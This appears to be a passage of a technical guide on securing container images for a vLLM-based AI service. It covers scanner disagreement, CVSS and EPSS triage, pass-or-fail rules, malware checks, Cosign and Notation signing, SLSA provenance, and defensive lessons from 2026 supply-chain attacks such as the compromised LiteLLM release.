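The 3.7% of images without findings may still have vulnerabilities. Syft listed no components for the same percentage of images, partly because some of its runs failed. If these are mostly the same images, the scanners had no components to look up for most of them.

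To compare the three vulnerability scanners, the researchers counted each combination of a flaw and a package within an image as one distinct finding. This gave 80.7 million findings:

| Who reported the finding | Share of distinct findings |
|---|---|
| One scanner only | 66.8% |
| Exactly two scanners | 30.5% |
| All three scanners | 2.7% |

The best single scanner reported 66.9% of the findings, so a team using it alone would not see the other third.

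Failed scans explain only a little of the disagreement among the three scanners. Trivy failed on about a fifth of the images, which ruled out three-way agreement on those images. Four in five of its error messages were for timeouts while waiting for a lock on its cache, which happen when several copies run in parallel. Adjusting for the failed runs raises three-way agreement only to about 3.4%.

Grype and Trivy shared 22.2 million of the roughly 26.8 million findings that at least two scanners reported, so OSV-Scanner's findings seldom matched those of the other two. Naming may explain more of the disagreement. Databases sometimes give one flaw several identifiers or file it under different package names, and this method would count each combination separately. A much smaller 2021 study by Kaur and colleagues, which the researchers cite, found more agreement. On 44 images, the overlap between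 pairs of scanners was 0.59 to 0.80, where 1 means identical results.

It is also unclear how many real flaws the best scanner missed. The 80.7 million findings include an unknown number of false alarms, and a scanner that correctly ignores flaws Canonical has repaired will report fewer findings. The findings come from static scans, so they don't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaws in a running container. Kapelinski and colleagues recommend running at least two scanners with different databases. This is good advice, although the team will have more false alarms to sort through.

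The scanners differed on severity as well. OSV-Scanner rated 9.8% of its findings critical, compared with 3.7% for Grype and 3.3% for Trivy. If a team blocks every image with a critical finding, its choice of scanner will affect how many images it blocks.

The study also measured how far a flaw in a base image can spread. A flaw in zlib, a compression library, was present in 23,013 of the scanned images, and about 1.13 million images had inherited an affected layer. A flaw in the OpenSSL library libcrypto3 reached slightly more, about 1.14 million. These counts miss some affected images because the researchers had mapped the layers of only 44% of Docker Hub's repositories, but they may also include child images that installed a repaired zlib in a later layer.

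Dockle found an unsafe setting in 98.0% of images, but this figure is less useful because nearly all of them got the same warning, that a signature check called content trust was off. Content trust is a setting on the computer that pulls the image. The more relevant finding is that 79.1% of the images had no dedicated user account and so run as root by default, as vLLM's official image does.

The security company Kaspersky scanned 100 randomly chosen Docker Hub images with up to a million downloads and found critical flaws in 64 of them, Davison (2026) reports in *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities*. Only one in ten images was fully up to date. ChimangoScan found critical flaws in 93.4% of a much larger sample. Chance could shift Kaspersky's 64% by about nine points either way, which is not enough to explain the gap. A likelier reason is that Kaspersky used only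 its own commercial scanner, while ChimangoScan counted an image if any of three scanners found a critical flaw.

### More CVEs and less official analysis

The number of published software flaws (CVEs) has roughly doubled in a year. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Serious flaws have also increased. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high and critical CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

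VulnCheck's total amounts to more than 300 new CVEs a day, so an image that passes a scan on Monday can fail on Friday even if nothing in it has changed. The team should rescan its running images daily, which it can do from the stored SBOMs without downloading the images again.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to aim to add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Since 15 April 2026, it has done this only for CVEs that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026). It also no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has provided one. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions grew faster. It moved its backlog of flaws published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

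A scanner that depends on NVD's product lists may therefore miss a new flaw or show it without a severity. Teams need scanners that also use data from Linux distributors and from databases for particular programming languages. They also need to decide how to handle findings without a severity. Six of the 29 findings in Chainguard's June list were rated "Unknown", though NIST's change may not be the reason. A rule that blocks only high and critical findings would let all six through.

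### What a severity score measures

Most severity ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the basic formula for a flaw whose effects stay within one system is:

```
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))
exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
score          = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal
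```

C, I and A measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The other four values are higher when the attack is easier. They cover where the attack can come from (AV), how complex it is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). The maximum score is 10, and a vulnerability with no impact scores 0.

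The formula explains why the dependency-confusion flaw in vLLM's build, CVE-2026-54232, scores 8.8 in the public CVE record but only 5.7 from Red Hat, which calls its score preliminary. Both scores assume that the attack comes over the network and needs a user's involvement, and both rate the damage to confidentiality and integrity as high. They differ on three values:

| | CVE record | Red Hat |
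|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | High (0.44) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | High (0.27) |
| Damage to availability | High (0.56) | None (0) |
| Exploitability | 2.84 | 0.51 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.18 |
| Score | 8.8 (high) | 5.7 (medium) |

About three quarters of the gap between the CVE record's score and Red Hat's comes from exploitability. The attacker needed only a free PyPI account, which fits the CVE record's "none" for privileges better than Red Hat's "high". But Red Hat's lower score better reflects the risk to someone who runs a finished image, because attackers can exploit the flaw only while someone is building an image.

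A rule that blocks high-severity findings would reject the team's old `v0.11.0` image under the CVE record's score but accept it under Red Hat's. Neither result suits the team, because its risk depends mainly on whether it builds vLLM from the old source code.

One scan can even give the same flaw two severities. Chainguard's June list shows CVE-2026-34993 and CVE-2026-47265 as high in its entries for vLLM but medium in its entries for aiohttp, a Python networking library.

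### Sorting the findings of a real scan

If the list is short, the team can look up every finding. Chainguard listed only seven for its `vllm-openai` image in November 2026. Two were rated high severity, in SQLite and the C library glibc. Most scans produce more findings, which the team has to sort.

Suppose the team also wants to run Dify, an open-source platform for building applications on language models, in front of its vLLM server. Dify publishes results from Docker's scanner, Docker Scout, with 10 critical and 21 high findings. One flaw appears twice, so there are 30 different CVEs. Grouping the 31 rows by package makes them easier to handle:

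| Package | Critical | High | Version that fixes all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go standard library | 1 | 10 | 1.25.11 |
| crypto | 7 | 2 | 0.52.0 |
| net | 1 | 2 | 0.55.0 |
| sdk | 0 | 2 | 1.43.0 |
| v5 (5.16.4) | 0 | 1 | 5.19.0 |
| v5 (5.6.2) | 0 | 1 | 5.9.0 |
| grpc | 1 | 0 | 1.79.3 |
| otel | 0 | 1 | 1.41.0 |
| thrift | 0 | 1 | 0.23.0 |
| nltk | 0 | 1 | None |

The two "v5" entries appear to be different packages. Full names of Go packages often end in a version number, and the listing seems to show only the last part.

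Upgrading crypto, net and the Go standard library would remove 23 of the 31 rows, including nine of the ten critical ones. The invented team cannot easily upgrade them because they are compiled into Dify's programs. It has to either build Dify from source or wait for Dify to rebuild the image. In a scan result, "fixed" means that the library's developers have released a repaired version, which the image's publisher may not have used yet.

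The team next checks which flaws attackers are already using. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists these in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which a script can compare with the 30 CVE numbers. The team puts any flaw in the catalogue first, whatever its score.

A flaw's absence from KEV is weaker evidence than its presence. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports that CISA added 324 flaws in 2026 up to 27 November. Microsoft and Cisco products account for the most entries. VulnCheck's own catalogue has 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026, about 1.4% of the year's CVEs. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google counted only 141 in the first eight months. These counts differ so much that attackers may well be using a flaw in an image's library that is not on CISA's list.

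For the remaining flaws, the team can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days and gives a percentile that ranks it against other flaws. GitHub (2024) gives the example of a flaw with a probability of 90.534% at the 95th percentile, which means that 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited. The probability is more useful than the percentile, because most flaws have such a low probability that one can rank high and still be unlikely to be exploited. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes the new version of the model, released on 15 June 2026, as 23% better than the previous one, but the company helped to create EPSS.

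EPSS covers attacks anywhere in the world and doesn't account for the team's network. Small probabilities also add up. If each of the 30 flaws had a 1% chance of exploitation within the month and the chances were independent, attackers would have a 26% chance of exploiting at least one.

The team then checks reachability, meaning whether an attacker could get the deployed program to run the vulnerable code. The flaw in NLTK, a Python library for processing text, deserves this check most because it has no fix. It is a path traversal flaw, in which a crafted file name makes a program access a file outside the folder it should use. The team would look for calls to the affected function in Dify's code and check whether a user could influence the file name. If no user could, it could accept the flaw for now.

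The Go findings need more reading because the listing's description column only repeats the CVE number in all 23 rows. The Go project's govulncheck tool can help by checking whether a program uses functions with known flaws. Such tools can be wrong, for example when a program chooses which function to call while it is running, so whoever decides that a flaw is unreachable should record the reason and a date for checking again.

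A publisher can save its users much of this work with a VEX document. For each flaw, the document gives a status of affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" status should come with a reason, for example that the program never runs the vulnerable code. Many scanners can read these documents and hide the findings that do not apply. But publishers are judging their own products and benefit from a short list, so the team should keep the unfiltered results and check the reason given for dismissing any critical flaw. An attacker who controls a publisher's release process might also be able to publish a false VEX document.

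CISA turned similar questions into deadlines in June 2026. Its directive BOD 26-04 tells US federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and put off the rest. CISA (2026) recommends the approach to other organisations too. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions:

1. Can outsiders reach the system?
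2. Is the flaw on the KEV list?
3. Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
4. Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

The fixed deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, though some flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. In the worst case, an agency has three days and must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the deadlines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

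Three days is not excessive for an exposed system. Cornelißen reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using a public demonstration of a flaw began within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. The example team has more time because its vLLM server is open only to staff, but an attacker who took over an employee's laptop could still reach the server.

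### A pass-or-fail rule

If people judge every scan from scratch, they will probably approve more when a deadline is close. The team therefore writes down a rule and has the pipeline apply it:

| Scan result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A scanner failed, its database is more than a day old, or its package list lacks vLLM, PyTorch or Ubuntu's packages | Block |
| A flaw is on the KEV list | Block |
| A malware scanner reports a match | Block until someone has investigated |
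| A high or critical flaw has had a fix for more than seven days in a version the team can install | Block |
| Any other high or critical flaw, a flaw of unknown severity, or one with an EPSS probability of at least 10% | Block unless a named person has accepted it for up to 30 days |
| All other flaws | Pass, and fix them in the weekly update |

If two scanners give different severities, the higher one counts. The seven days match the waiting period for new packages. The 10% and 30 days are arbitrary starting points, which the team should adjust once it knows how many images the rule blocks.

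A strict rule can also make the team less safe. If the new image has one critical flaw and the running image has three, blocking the new one keeps the worse image in service. The reviewer should therefore see the scan results for both images and be able to approve a new image that improves on the current one.

A failed scan also has to block the image. Otherwise, the cache problem that stopped Trivy on a fifth of ChimangoScan's images could let unscanned images through. By default, Trivy and Grype exit normally even if they find vulnerabilities, and return an error code when the scan itself fails. Some pipelines ignore scanner error codes so that findings do not interrupt a release, but this also hides failed scans. The invented team's scanners only write reports, and a separate script applies the rule. The script blocks the image if a report is missing, incomplete or for a different digest.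 Parallel scans use separate cache directories so that they do not wait for each other.

Secret scanners need different treatment. Nearly all of TruffleHog's hits in ChimangoScan were false alarms, so Kapelinski and colleagues advise against blocking a deployment on unchecked hits. The team should block it when a person or tool has confirmed that a credential is real.

An image can pass this rule and still be dangerous, because the rule misses unpublished flaws and vendored code without a package record. Like the SBOM, it also leaves out the model weights. Someone may also accept a flaw after wrongly judging it unreachable.

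### Looking for malicious code

A CVE scan won't detect a freshly poisoned image, because nobody has catalogued the malicious code yet. Most malicious packages never get a CVE entry. Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* (2026) counted 192,742 malicious packages in 2025, four times the number of CVEs, with 142,256 of them in November, during a worm attack. A separate public list gives malicious packages identifiers beginning with "MAL". The database behind OSV-Scanner includes this list, so the scanner can warn about a package once somebody has reported it.

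Malware scanners check the contents of each file against hashes and byte patterns from known malware, and many also look for suspicious features such as disguised code. This works well for common programs such as the XMRig miner, but less well for a new credential stealer that nobody has analysed. Antivirus programs often skip very large files by default, and some PyTorch and CUDA libraries are hundreds of megabytes or more, so the team should raise the size limit and check the log for skipped files.

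The team can also check its image against the original packages. For PyTorch, it would download the same version from PyTorch's own server, unpack it, and compare the hashes of its files with those in the image. This would reveal an altered library that the SBOM lists as normal, but it would not help if the attacker had poisoned the original package. The team should also look at every `.pth` file with an `import` line. Some legitimate packages include such files, so a new or unexplained one matters more than how many there are.

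A behaviour scanner runs the image and records what it does. The team can do this on an isolated machine with the same type of GPU:

1. Load the model weights in advance and turn off vLLM's usage statistics, so that the server has no reason to contact the internet.
2. Give the container decoy credentials that raise an alarm if anyone uses them.
3. Start the server, transcribe a sample recording, and record every new process, opened file and attempted connection.
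4. Compare the record with one from the version already in use.

A stealer like the one in Trivy would probably show up here when it searched for credentials and tried to send them out. A quiet run does not prove the image is clean, because malware can wait for days or stay inactive if the machine looks like a test system. The XZ backdoor did nothing visible until someone connected with the right key.

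Kaspersky, which sells a container scanner, recommends malware scans for every finished image. The advice is still sensible, since a scan is little trouble compared with a stolen credential. The behaviour test takes more work, so the team might run it only when the base image changes or the SBOM shows a new package.

### Running the scanner safely

A scanner reads files from people the team does not fully trust, and the scanner itself may be malicious. It needs the image and a vulnerability database, but no registry password, Docker control socket or internet access during the scan. Kapelinski and colleagues ran their scanners on exported copies of the images, and the team can do the same:

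```
set -euo pipefail
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --cap-drop ALL \
    --user "$(id -u)" \
    -v "$PWD/image.tar:/image.tar:ro" \
    -v "$PWD/db-copy:/cache" -v "$PWD/scratch:/tmp" \
    registry.example/trivy@sha256:DIGEST image \
    --input /image.tar --cache-dir /cache \
    --skip-db-update --skip-java-db-update --offline-scan \
    --format json > trivy.json
```

An earlier job exports the image to `image.tar` and downloads the database, so the scanner needs no credentials. The command runs an approved copy of Trivy, pinned to its digest. The `--network none` option cuts off the container's network access, and `--cap-drop ALL` removes special system privileges. The first line stops the job if the scan fails. The team has to update the database every day but can keep the same scanner version until a newer one has passed the waiting period.

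With these settings, a malicious scanner could read the image but would find no credentials to steal and have no direct way to send data out. It could still report no flaws in a bad image. Running Grype in a second container with the same restrictions makes a false report easier to notice, because an empty report from one scanner would stand out beside a long one from the other.

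## Signing images and checking where they came from

The hypothetical team's `vllm-audio` image has passed its scans, but a scan can't show that the team's own pipeline built it. Someone with a stolen push token could replace the image in the registry after the scan, and the replacement might pass a scan too. To detect this, the pipeline signs the image it built, and anyone who uses the image checks the signature first.

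### What a signature covers

A signing tool writes the image's digest into a short statement and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The digest changes if the configuration or any layer changes, so one signature covers the whole image.

The signature protects the digest, not the tag. Sigstore, an open-source project that develops signing tools, advises always signing by digest, because a tag may point to an image the signer didn't intend to sign. The team therefore has its build tool write the new digest to a file, and the signing job reads it from there. The build command also produces an SBOM, so this digest belongs to an index that lists both the image and the SBOM, and signing the index covers both.

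If a signature doesn't cover the tag, an attacker with push rights could move the tag `2026-12-05` back to an image from a year earlier. A signature check would accept the old image because its signature is genuine, even though the image has a year's worth of known flaws. The team avoids this by deploying the image by digest.

### Signing with a long-lived key

Cosign is Sigstore's tool for signing container images. The commands below are for Cosign 3, and GoLinuxCloud's *Sign and Verify Container Images with Cosign* uses version 3.1.2. The simplest method uses a key pair:

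```
cosign generate-key-pair
cosign sign --key cosign.key registry.example/vllm-audio@sha256:DIGEST
cosign verify --key cosign.pub registry.example/vllm-audio@sha256:DIGEST
```

The first command creates a password-protected private key and a public key. The second signs the digest and stores the signature in the registry next to the image. The third downloads the signature, checks it against the public key, and confirms that it belongs to this digest.

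The private key is the weak point, because the team has to keep it secret for years while its pipeline uses it for every release. A key management service reduces the risk by signing on request without exposing the key to the pipeline. Users also need to get the right public key. LiteLLM keeps its public key in its source repository and recommended downloading it by commit hash, since a tag could be moved to a commit with a different key.

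Replacing a signing key makes older images harder to check, as LiteLLM found. It started signing its images after the March 2026 attack, with one key for every release. In October, attackers got into its release pipeline, and LiteLLM replaced the key two days later. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* now tells users to trust the old key only for images published before the malicious release on 21 October. A user who still runs an old version therefore has to check its publication date as well as its signature. LiteLLM stopped using stored keys for new releases on 15 November.

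### Keyless signing

LiteLLM switched to keyless signing, which still uses a key but discards it after a single signature. If the invented team builds its image with GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, keyless signing works like this:

1. The release job asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived statement of which workflow is running, in which repository and on which branch. Someone signing by hand would log in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft instead, according to Sigstore's *Signing Containers*.
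2. Cosign creates a new key pair in memory.
3. Cosign sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow for ten minutes.
4. Cosign signs the digest and records the signature in Rekor, a public log designed to make later changes to its entries detectable.
5. Cosign stores the signature and certificate with the image and discards the private key.

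To verify the image, Cosign checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the expected workflow, and that the signature matches the digest. It also checks that the signature's timestamp falls within the certificate's short lifetime, so the image still passes years after the certificate expires.

Keyless signing leaves no key file to steal, but an attacker who controls the workflow can still sign. A publisher can look for this afterwards by searching the public log for signatures under its own identity that it didn't make.

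The log also makes some information public. Cosign warns people before they sign that the record may include personal details such as an email address. The team's image is private, but its log entry would reveal the image's digest and the name of the workflow. A company that objects to this can run its own Sigstore servers or use a stored key.

### Naming the expected signer

A signature is useful only if the check names the person or system that should have made it. This command doesn't:

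```
cosign verify \
    --certificate-identity-regexp '.*' \
    --certificate-oidc-issuer-regexp '.*' \
    registry.example/vllm-audio:2026-12-05
```

The pattern `.*` matches any text, so the command accepts a signature from anyone who can log in to Sigstore. An attacker with a stolen push token could therefore pass the check by uploading a poisoned image, moving the tag to it, and signing it with their own free account.

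The correct check names one workflow on one branch and identifies the image by digest:

```
WORKFLOW="$GITHUB/example/vllm-audio/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main"

cosign verify \
    --certificate-identity "$WORKFLOW" \
    --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER" \
    registry.example/vllm-audio@sha256:DIGEST
```

GITHUB contains GitHub's web address, and ISSUER contains the address of its token service. The attacker's signature now fails verification because the certificate names the attacker's account. The team should keep these expected values with its deployment files and never read them from the registry, where the attacker could change them.

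A pattern can be too loose even if it specifies the right project. Project Bluefin's *Supply Chain Security*, which covers a Linux system distributed as container images, gives a command whose pattern includes the repository and the workflow file but no branch. Someone who could create a branch in the repository could edit the workflow on that branch, run it, and get a matching signature. LiteLLM tells its users to give the exact identity for this reason.

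### Notation and ordinary certificates

Notation, the Notary Project's signing tool, uses certificates from a conventional certificate authority. Signing and verification go as follows:

1. The team gets a signing certificate from its company's own authority or a commercial one such as DigiCert or GlobalSign. The authority checks who is applying and can revoke the certificate if someone misuses it, as Microsoft's *Sign container images by using Notation* explains.
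2. The pipeline runs `notation sign` on the image's digest. Notation pushes the signature to the registry and links it to the image, as Notary Project's *Quickstart* shows.
3. The person setting up verification adds the authority's root certificate to Notation's trust store. If the signer used a timestamping service, its root certificate goes in too, according to DigiCert's *Sign container images with notation CLI using notation plugin (recommended)*.
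4. That person writes a trust policy, which sets out which signers to trust and how strict to be.
5. `notation verify` checks the image against the policy.

The timestamp proves that the signer signed the image while the certificate was valid. This matters because a conventional certificate may expire while the image is still in use.

A trust policy for the team's image could look like this:

```
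{
  "version": "1.0",
  "trustPolicies": [{
    "name": "vllm-audio",
    "registryScopes": ["registry.example/vllm-audio"],
    "signatureVerification": {"level": "strict"},
    "trustStores": ["ca:example-company"],
    "trustedIdentities": [
      "x509.subject: C=US, ST=WA, O=Example Company, CN=vllm-audio release"
    ]
  }]
}
```

Putting `"*"` under `trustedIdentities` would repeat the mistake in the first Cosign command. Notation would accept every certificate from that authority, and a commercial authority has many customers. A star under `registryScopes`, as in the sample policy in JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, applies one policy to every repository. That's fine for a test, but in production Notation would then accept the `vllm-audio` certificate on any other image in the company. At the "audit" level, Notation only records an untrusted signer and lets the image through.

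| Method | What the signer has to protect | What the check should name | After a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosign with a stored key | The private key, for years | The public key | Replace the key and decide which old signatures to trust |
| Keyless Cosign | The workflow and the accounts that can change it | The workflow and the token service | Remove the attacker's access and reject signatures made in that period |
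| Notation | The private key, until the certificate expires | The authority and the certificate's subject | Have the authority revoke the certificate |

Keyless Cosign suits the team because its pipeline already has a GitHub identity. Notation would make more sense for a company that already runs its own certificate authority.

### Docker Content Trust and how many people verify

Older guides recommend Docker Content Trust, which Docker introduced in 2015. It let people check that a tag pointed to the content its publisher had signed, and it relied on a separate server, Notary v1. Docker started to retire it in July 2025 and will shut down the server on 8 December 2026, according to Docker (2026). The Notary v1 code no longer has maintainers, and most publishers that sign have moved to newer tools. Microsoft will keep the feature in its Azure registry until 31 March 2028.

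Users who have set `DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST=1` need to remove it before the shutdown, or their pulls may fail. Pulls will then keep working, but without a signature check. Docker can't convert the old signatures, so publishers have to sign their images again with Cosign or Notation.

Fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub pulls use Content Trust, the same figure Docker (2025) gave a year earlier. This figure excludes people who verify images with Cosign or Notation, so it doesn't measure how common verification is overall. But it suggests that very few people will turn on an optional check, even one built into a tool they already use. An ordinary `docker pull` doesn't check Cosign or Notation signatures either, so a publisher's signature protects only the users who set up verification themselves.

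### Which AI images have signatures

The vLLM project does not appear to sign its official image. Luu describes its release process from choosing a commit to testing the finished images and mentions no signing step, and vLLM's Docker instructions don't explain how to verify a signature. The team can check a particular release by running `cosign tree` on its digest, which lists any signatures and attestations stored with the image.

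Several alternatives are signed, including NVIDIA's vLLM image on NGC and the vLLM 0.13.0 image from SUSE. Chainguard provides a signed build record for each release of its vLLM image. LiteLLM, one of the tools used around a model server, has signed its images on GitHub's registry since version 1.83.0. Kubernetes' *KEP-3031* says the Kubernetes project signs its official images and has chosen Sigstore's tools.

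Even a publisher that signs its images can release one without a signature. Grafana Labs signs the images of Tempo, its system for tracing requests through software. The company's *Verify signed container images* explains that signing happens after publication and that a signing failure doesn't stop a release. A check that rejects all unsigned images will therefore sometimes reject a genuine one. The team should wait for the publisher to sign it, because an exception for unsigned images would also let in an attacker's.

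If the team stays with the official vLLM image, it can sign its own approved copy. The signature shows that the team reviewed that digest, but not who built the image. It is still useful because an attacker who replaces the copy in the private registry can't produce it. If the team uses NVIDIA's image instead, it should verify NVIDIA's signature before adding its own. A plain copy between registries may leave the signature behind, but `cosign copy` includes it.

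A signature shows who vouched for an image, but not whether the image is safe. SUSE's signed image, for example, had a critical flaw. A signature also stays valid when researchers discover new flaws in the image.

### Provenance

A signature shows who signed an image but not how it was built. A provenance attestation adds a signed record of the source code, build system and settings used to build the image with a particular digest. The usual format comes from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

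The team can download its provenance and check the signature with one command:

```
cosign verify-attestation --type slsaprovenance1 \
    --certificate-identity "$WORKFLOW" \
    --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER" \
    registry.example/vllm-audio@sha256:DIGEST > provenance.json
```

This proves that the record is genuine, but a record can be genuine and still describe a build from the wrong source. A script therefore has to compare its fields with the values the team expects. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* recommends most of the comparisons in this table:

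| Field | Expected value for `vllm-audio` | What the comparison prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The digest the team is about to deploy | Using another image's provenance |
| Builder | The company's approved build platform | A build on a laptop or an unknown server |
| Source repository | The company's `vllm-audio` repository | A build from a modified copy of the repository |
| Revision | A reviewed commit on the main branch | A build from code nobody approved |
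| Build type and parameters | The team's usual build file and options | Extra options that change what the build does |

A release candidate of the SLSA format suggests recording the exact commit in a list of everything the build downloaded, but SLSA does not require the list to be complete. If the commit is missing, the script should reject the image.

### What the SLSA levels rule out

How far the team can trust a provenance record depends on how easily someone could have forged it. SLSA version 1.2 has four build levels, which SLSA's *Build* defines:

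| Level | Requirement | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing | Any kind of tampering |
| L1 | A record of how the build happened | Some mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit | Forging the record, which is easy |
| L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Changes to the image after the build | Interference from another build, or misuse of the signing identity during the build |
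| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and from the signing secrets | Interference from other builds and theft of the signing secrets | Malicious source code, or an attack on the platform itself |

An unsigned provenance file attached by a build tool can reach only L1, which doesn't require a signature. At L2, an attacker with a stolen registry password can upload an altered image, but can't produce a matching record from the build platform. At L3, malicious code that runs during a build can still damage that build, but it can't sign as the platform or affect the next build.

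According to SLSA (2026), a team has to call a shared workflow that someone else maintains to reach L3 on GitHub. The signing certificate then names the shared workflow, so every project that uses it signs under the same identity. Checking the source repository is then essential, because otherwise an image from any project in the company could pass as `vllm-audio`.

SLSA's build levels don't cover how code gets into the repository, so version 1.2 adds a separate track for source code, with records of whether the project protected its branches and whether anyone reviewed a change. A team could require both kinds of record before it accepts an image.

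### Reproducible builds

A team can also check a build platform by building the same source somewhere else and comparing the digests. If an attacker has tampered with one platform, the digests will differ. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same inputs always produce the same bytes. The example team has already fixed most of its inputs by pinning the base image and the package hashes. It also has to remove differences such as file dates, which Python's compiled files can contain. Rebuilding the team's own small layer takes minutes, but rebuilding vLLM underneath it could take most of a day. If a package in the lock file is poisoned, both images will contain it and the digests will still match.

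### Malware with valid signatures

Signing works well against a stolen registry password. The stolen credentials used to publish Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 could not alone have produced a signature from Aqua Security's release workflow, so a check for that signature would probably have rejected the images. Pinning to a digest can't replace this check when a team first adopts an image. Docker points out that a digest doesn't show whether a trusted party built the image.

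Version 0.69.4 came from Aqua's own pipeline, and the signature entry in GitHub's advisory suggests it would have passed the signature check. Docker's account of the incident doesn't mention signatures for any of the three versions.

Three later attacks in 2026 leave less doubt. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, all with valid provenance. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages. LiteLLM lists version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, a Python package for calling Mistral AI's models, among the packages affected. SLSA describes how the attackers got into TanStack's pipeline:

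1. They proposed a code change from their own copy of the repository. A badly configured workflow ran their code with the original repository's access rights.
2. The code put malicious files in a build cache that the release workflow also used.
3. The release workflow loaded the cache. The malicious code then read the workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

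The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and main branch, so comparing those fields would not have exposed the attack. Several reports said that the packages had reached SLSA L3. The SLSA project puts them at L2, because L3 builds can't share a cache in this way or reach the signing identity. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but its published requirements do prohibit both. It also concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still get valid provenance.

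Both workflow runs that published the packages ended in failure, which could have exposed the attack. A test step failed after the malicious code had started running. Standard SLSA tools don't check whether a run succeeded, but the invented team could add that check to its own script. It could also allow only a separate signing job to request an identity token, and that job would use no cache and run no downloaded packages. Separating the jobs protects the signing identity, though the signing job would still sign a poisoned image if the build job produced one.

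On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages, again with valid provenance. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the attackers avoided code review by pushing commits that weren't on any branch. The provenance therefore named the correct repository but an unreviewed commit. A check that the commit was on the main branch should have rejected these packages.

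The third attack reached container images. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a mistake five months earlier:

1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It soon removed the file but never revoked the key.
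2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation.
3. The attacker used that token to run workflows that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. When the change didn't get approval, the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed it anyway.
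5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

A release normally needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to release fixes more often. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

The images were available for about two hours and forty minutes. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four tags that pointed to them on Docker Hub and GitHub's registry, including "latest" and "main-stable". The Python package was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security company Wiz in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

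A user who checked the image against LiteLLM's correct public key would presumably have seen a valid signature. Keyless signing might not have helped, because the attacker controlled the release workflow whose name goes into the certificate. A provenance check might have caught the unfamiliar source repository, but only if the record included what the pipeline downloaded as well as where the workflow was stored. The seven-day waiting period would have kept the image out of the invented team's registry even without these checks.

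### Signing model weights

The signature on `vllm-audio` doesn't cover the model weights, because the server loads them from a storage volume. OpenSSF's model-signing standard provides a way to sign them. The signing tool calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file next to the weights, so signing doesn't change them. Signers can use Sigstore's keyless method, a stored key or a conventional certificate, and users again have to name the signer they expect.

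A large model often consists of dozens of weight files along with settings and sometimes Python code. Signing them together lets a user detect a missing, added or altered file. This matters most for the Python files, because the sample vLLM command lets the server run them.

If the model's developer has signed the weights, the team can check that signature after downloading them. Otherwise, it can review one exact revision and sign its own copy. Either way, it should verify the files before each server start, because malware in an earlier container could have changed them on the volume. Reading 200 GB at 2 GB per second takes 100 seconds, which is usually tolerable. The check needs to run in a separate container so that a poisoned server image can't fake the result.

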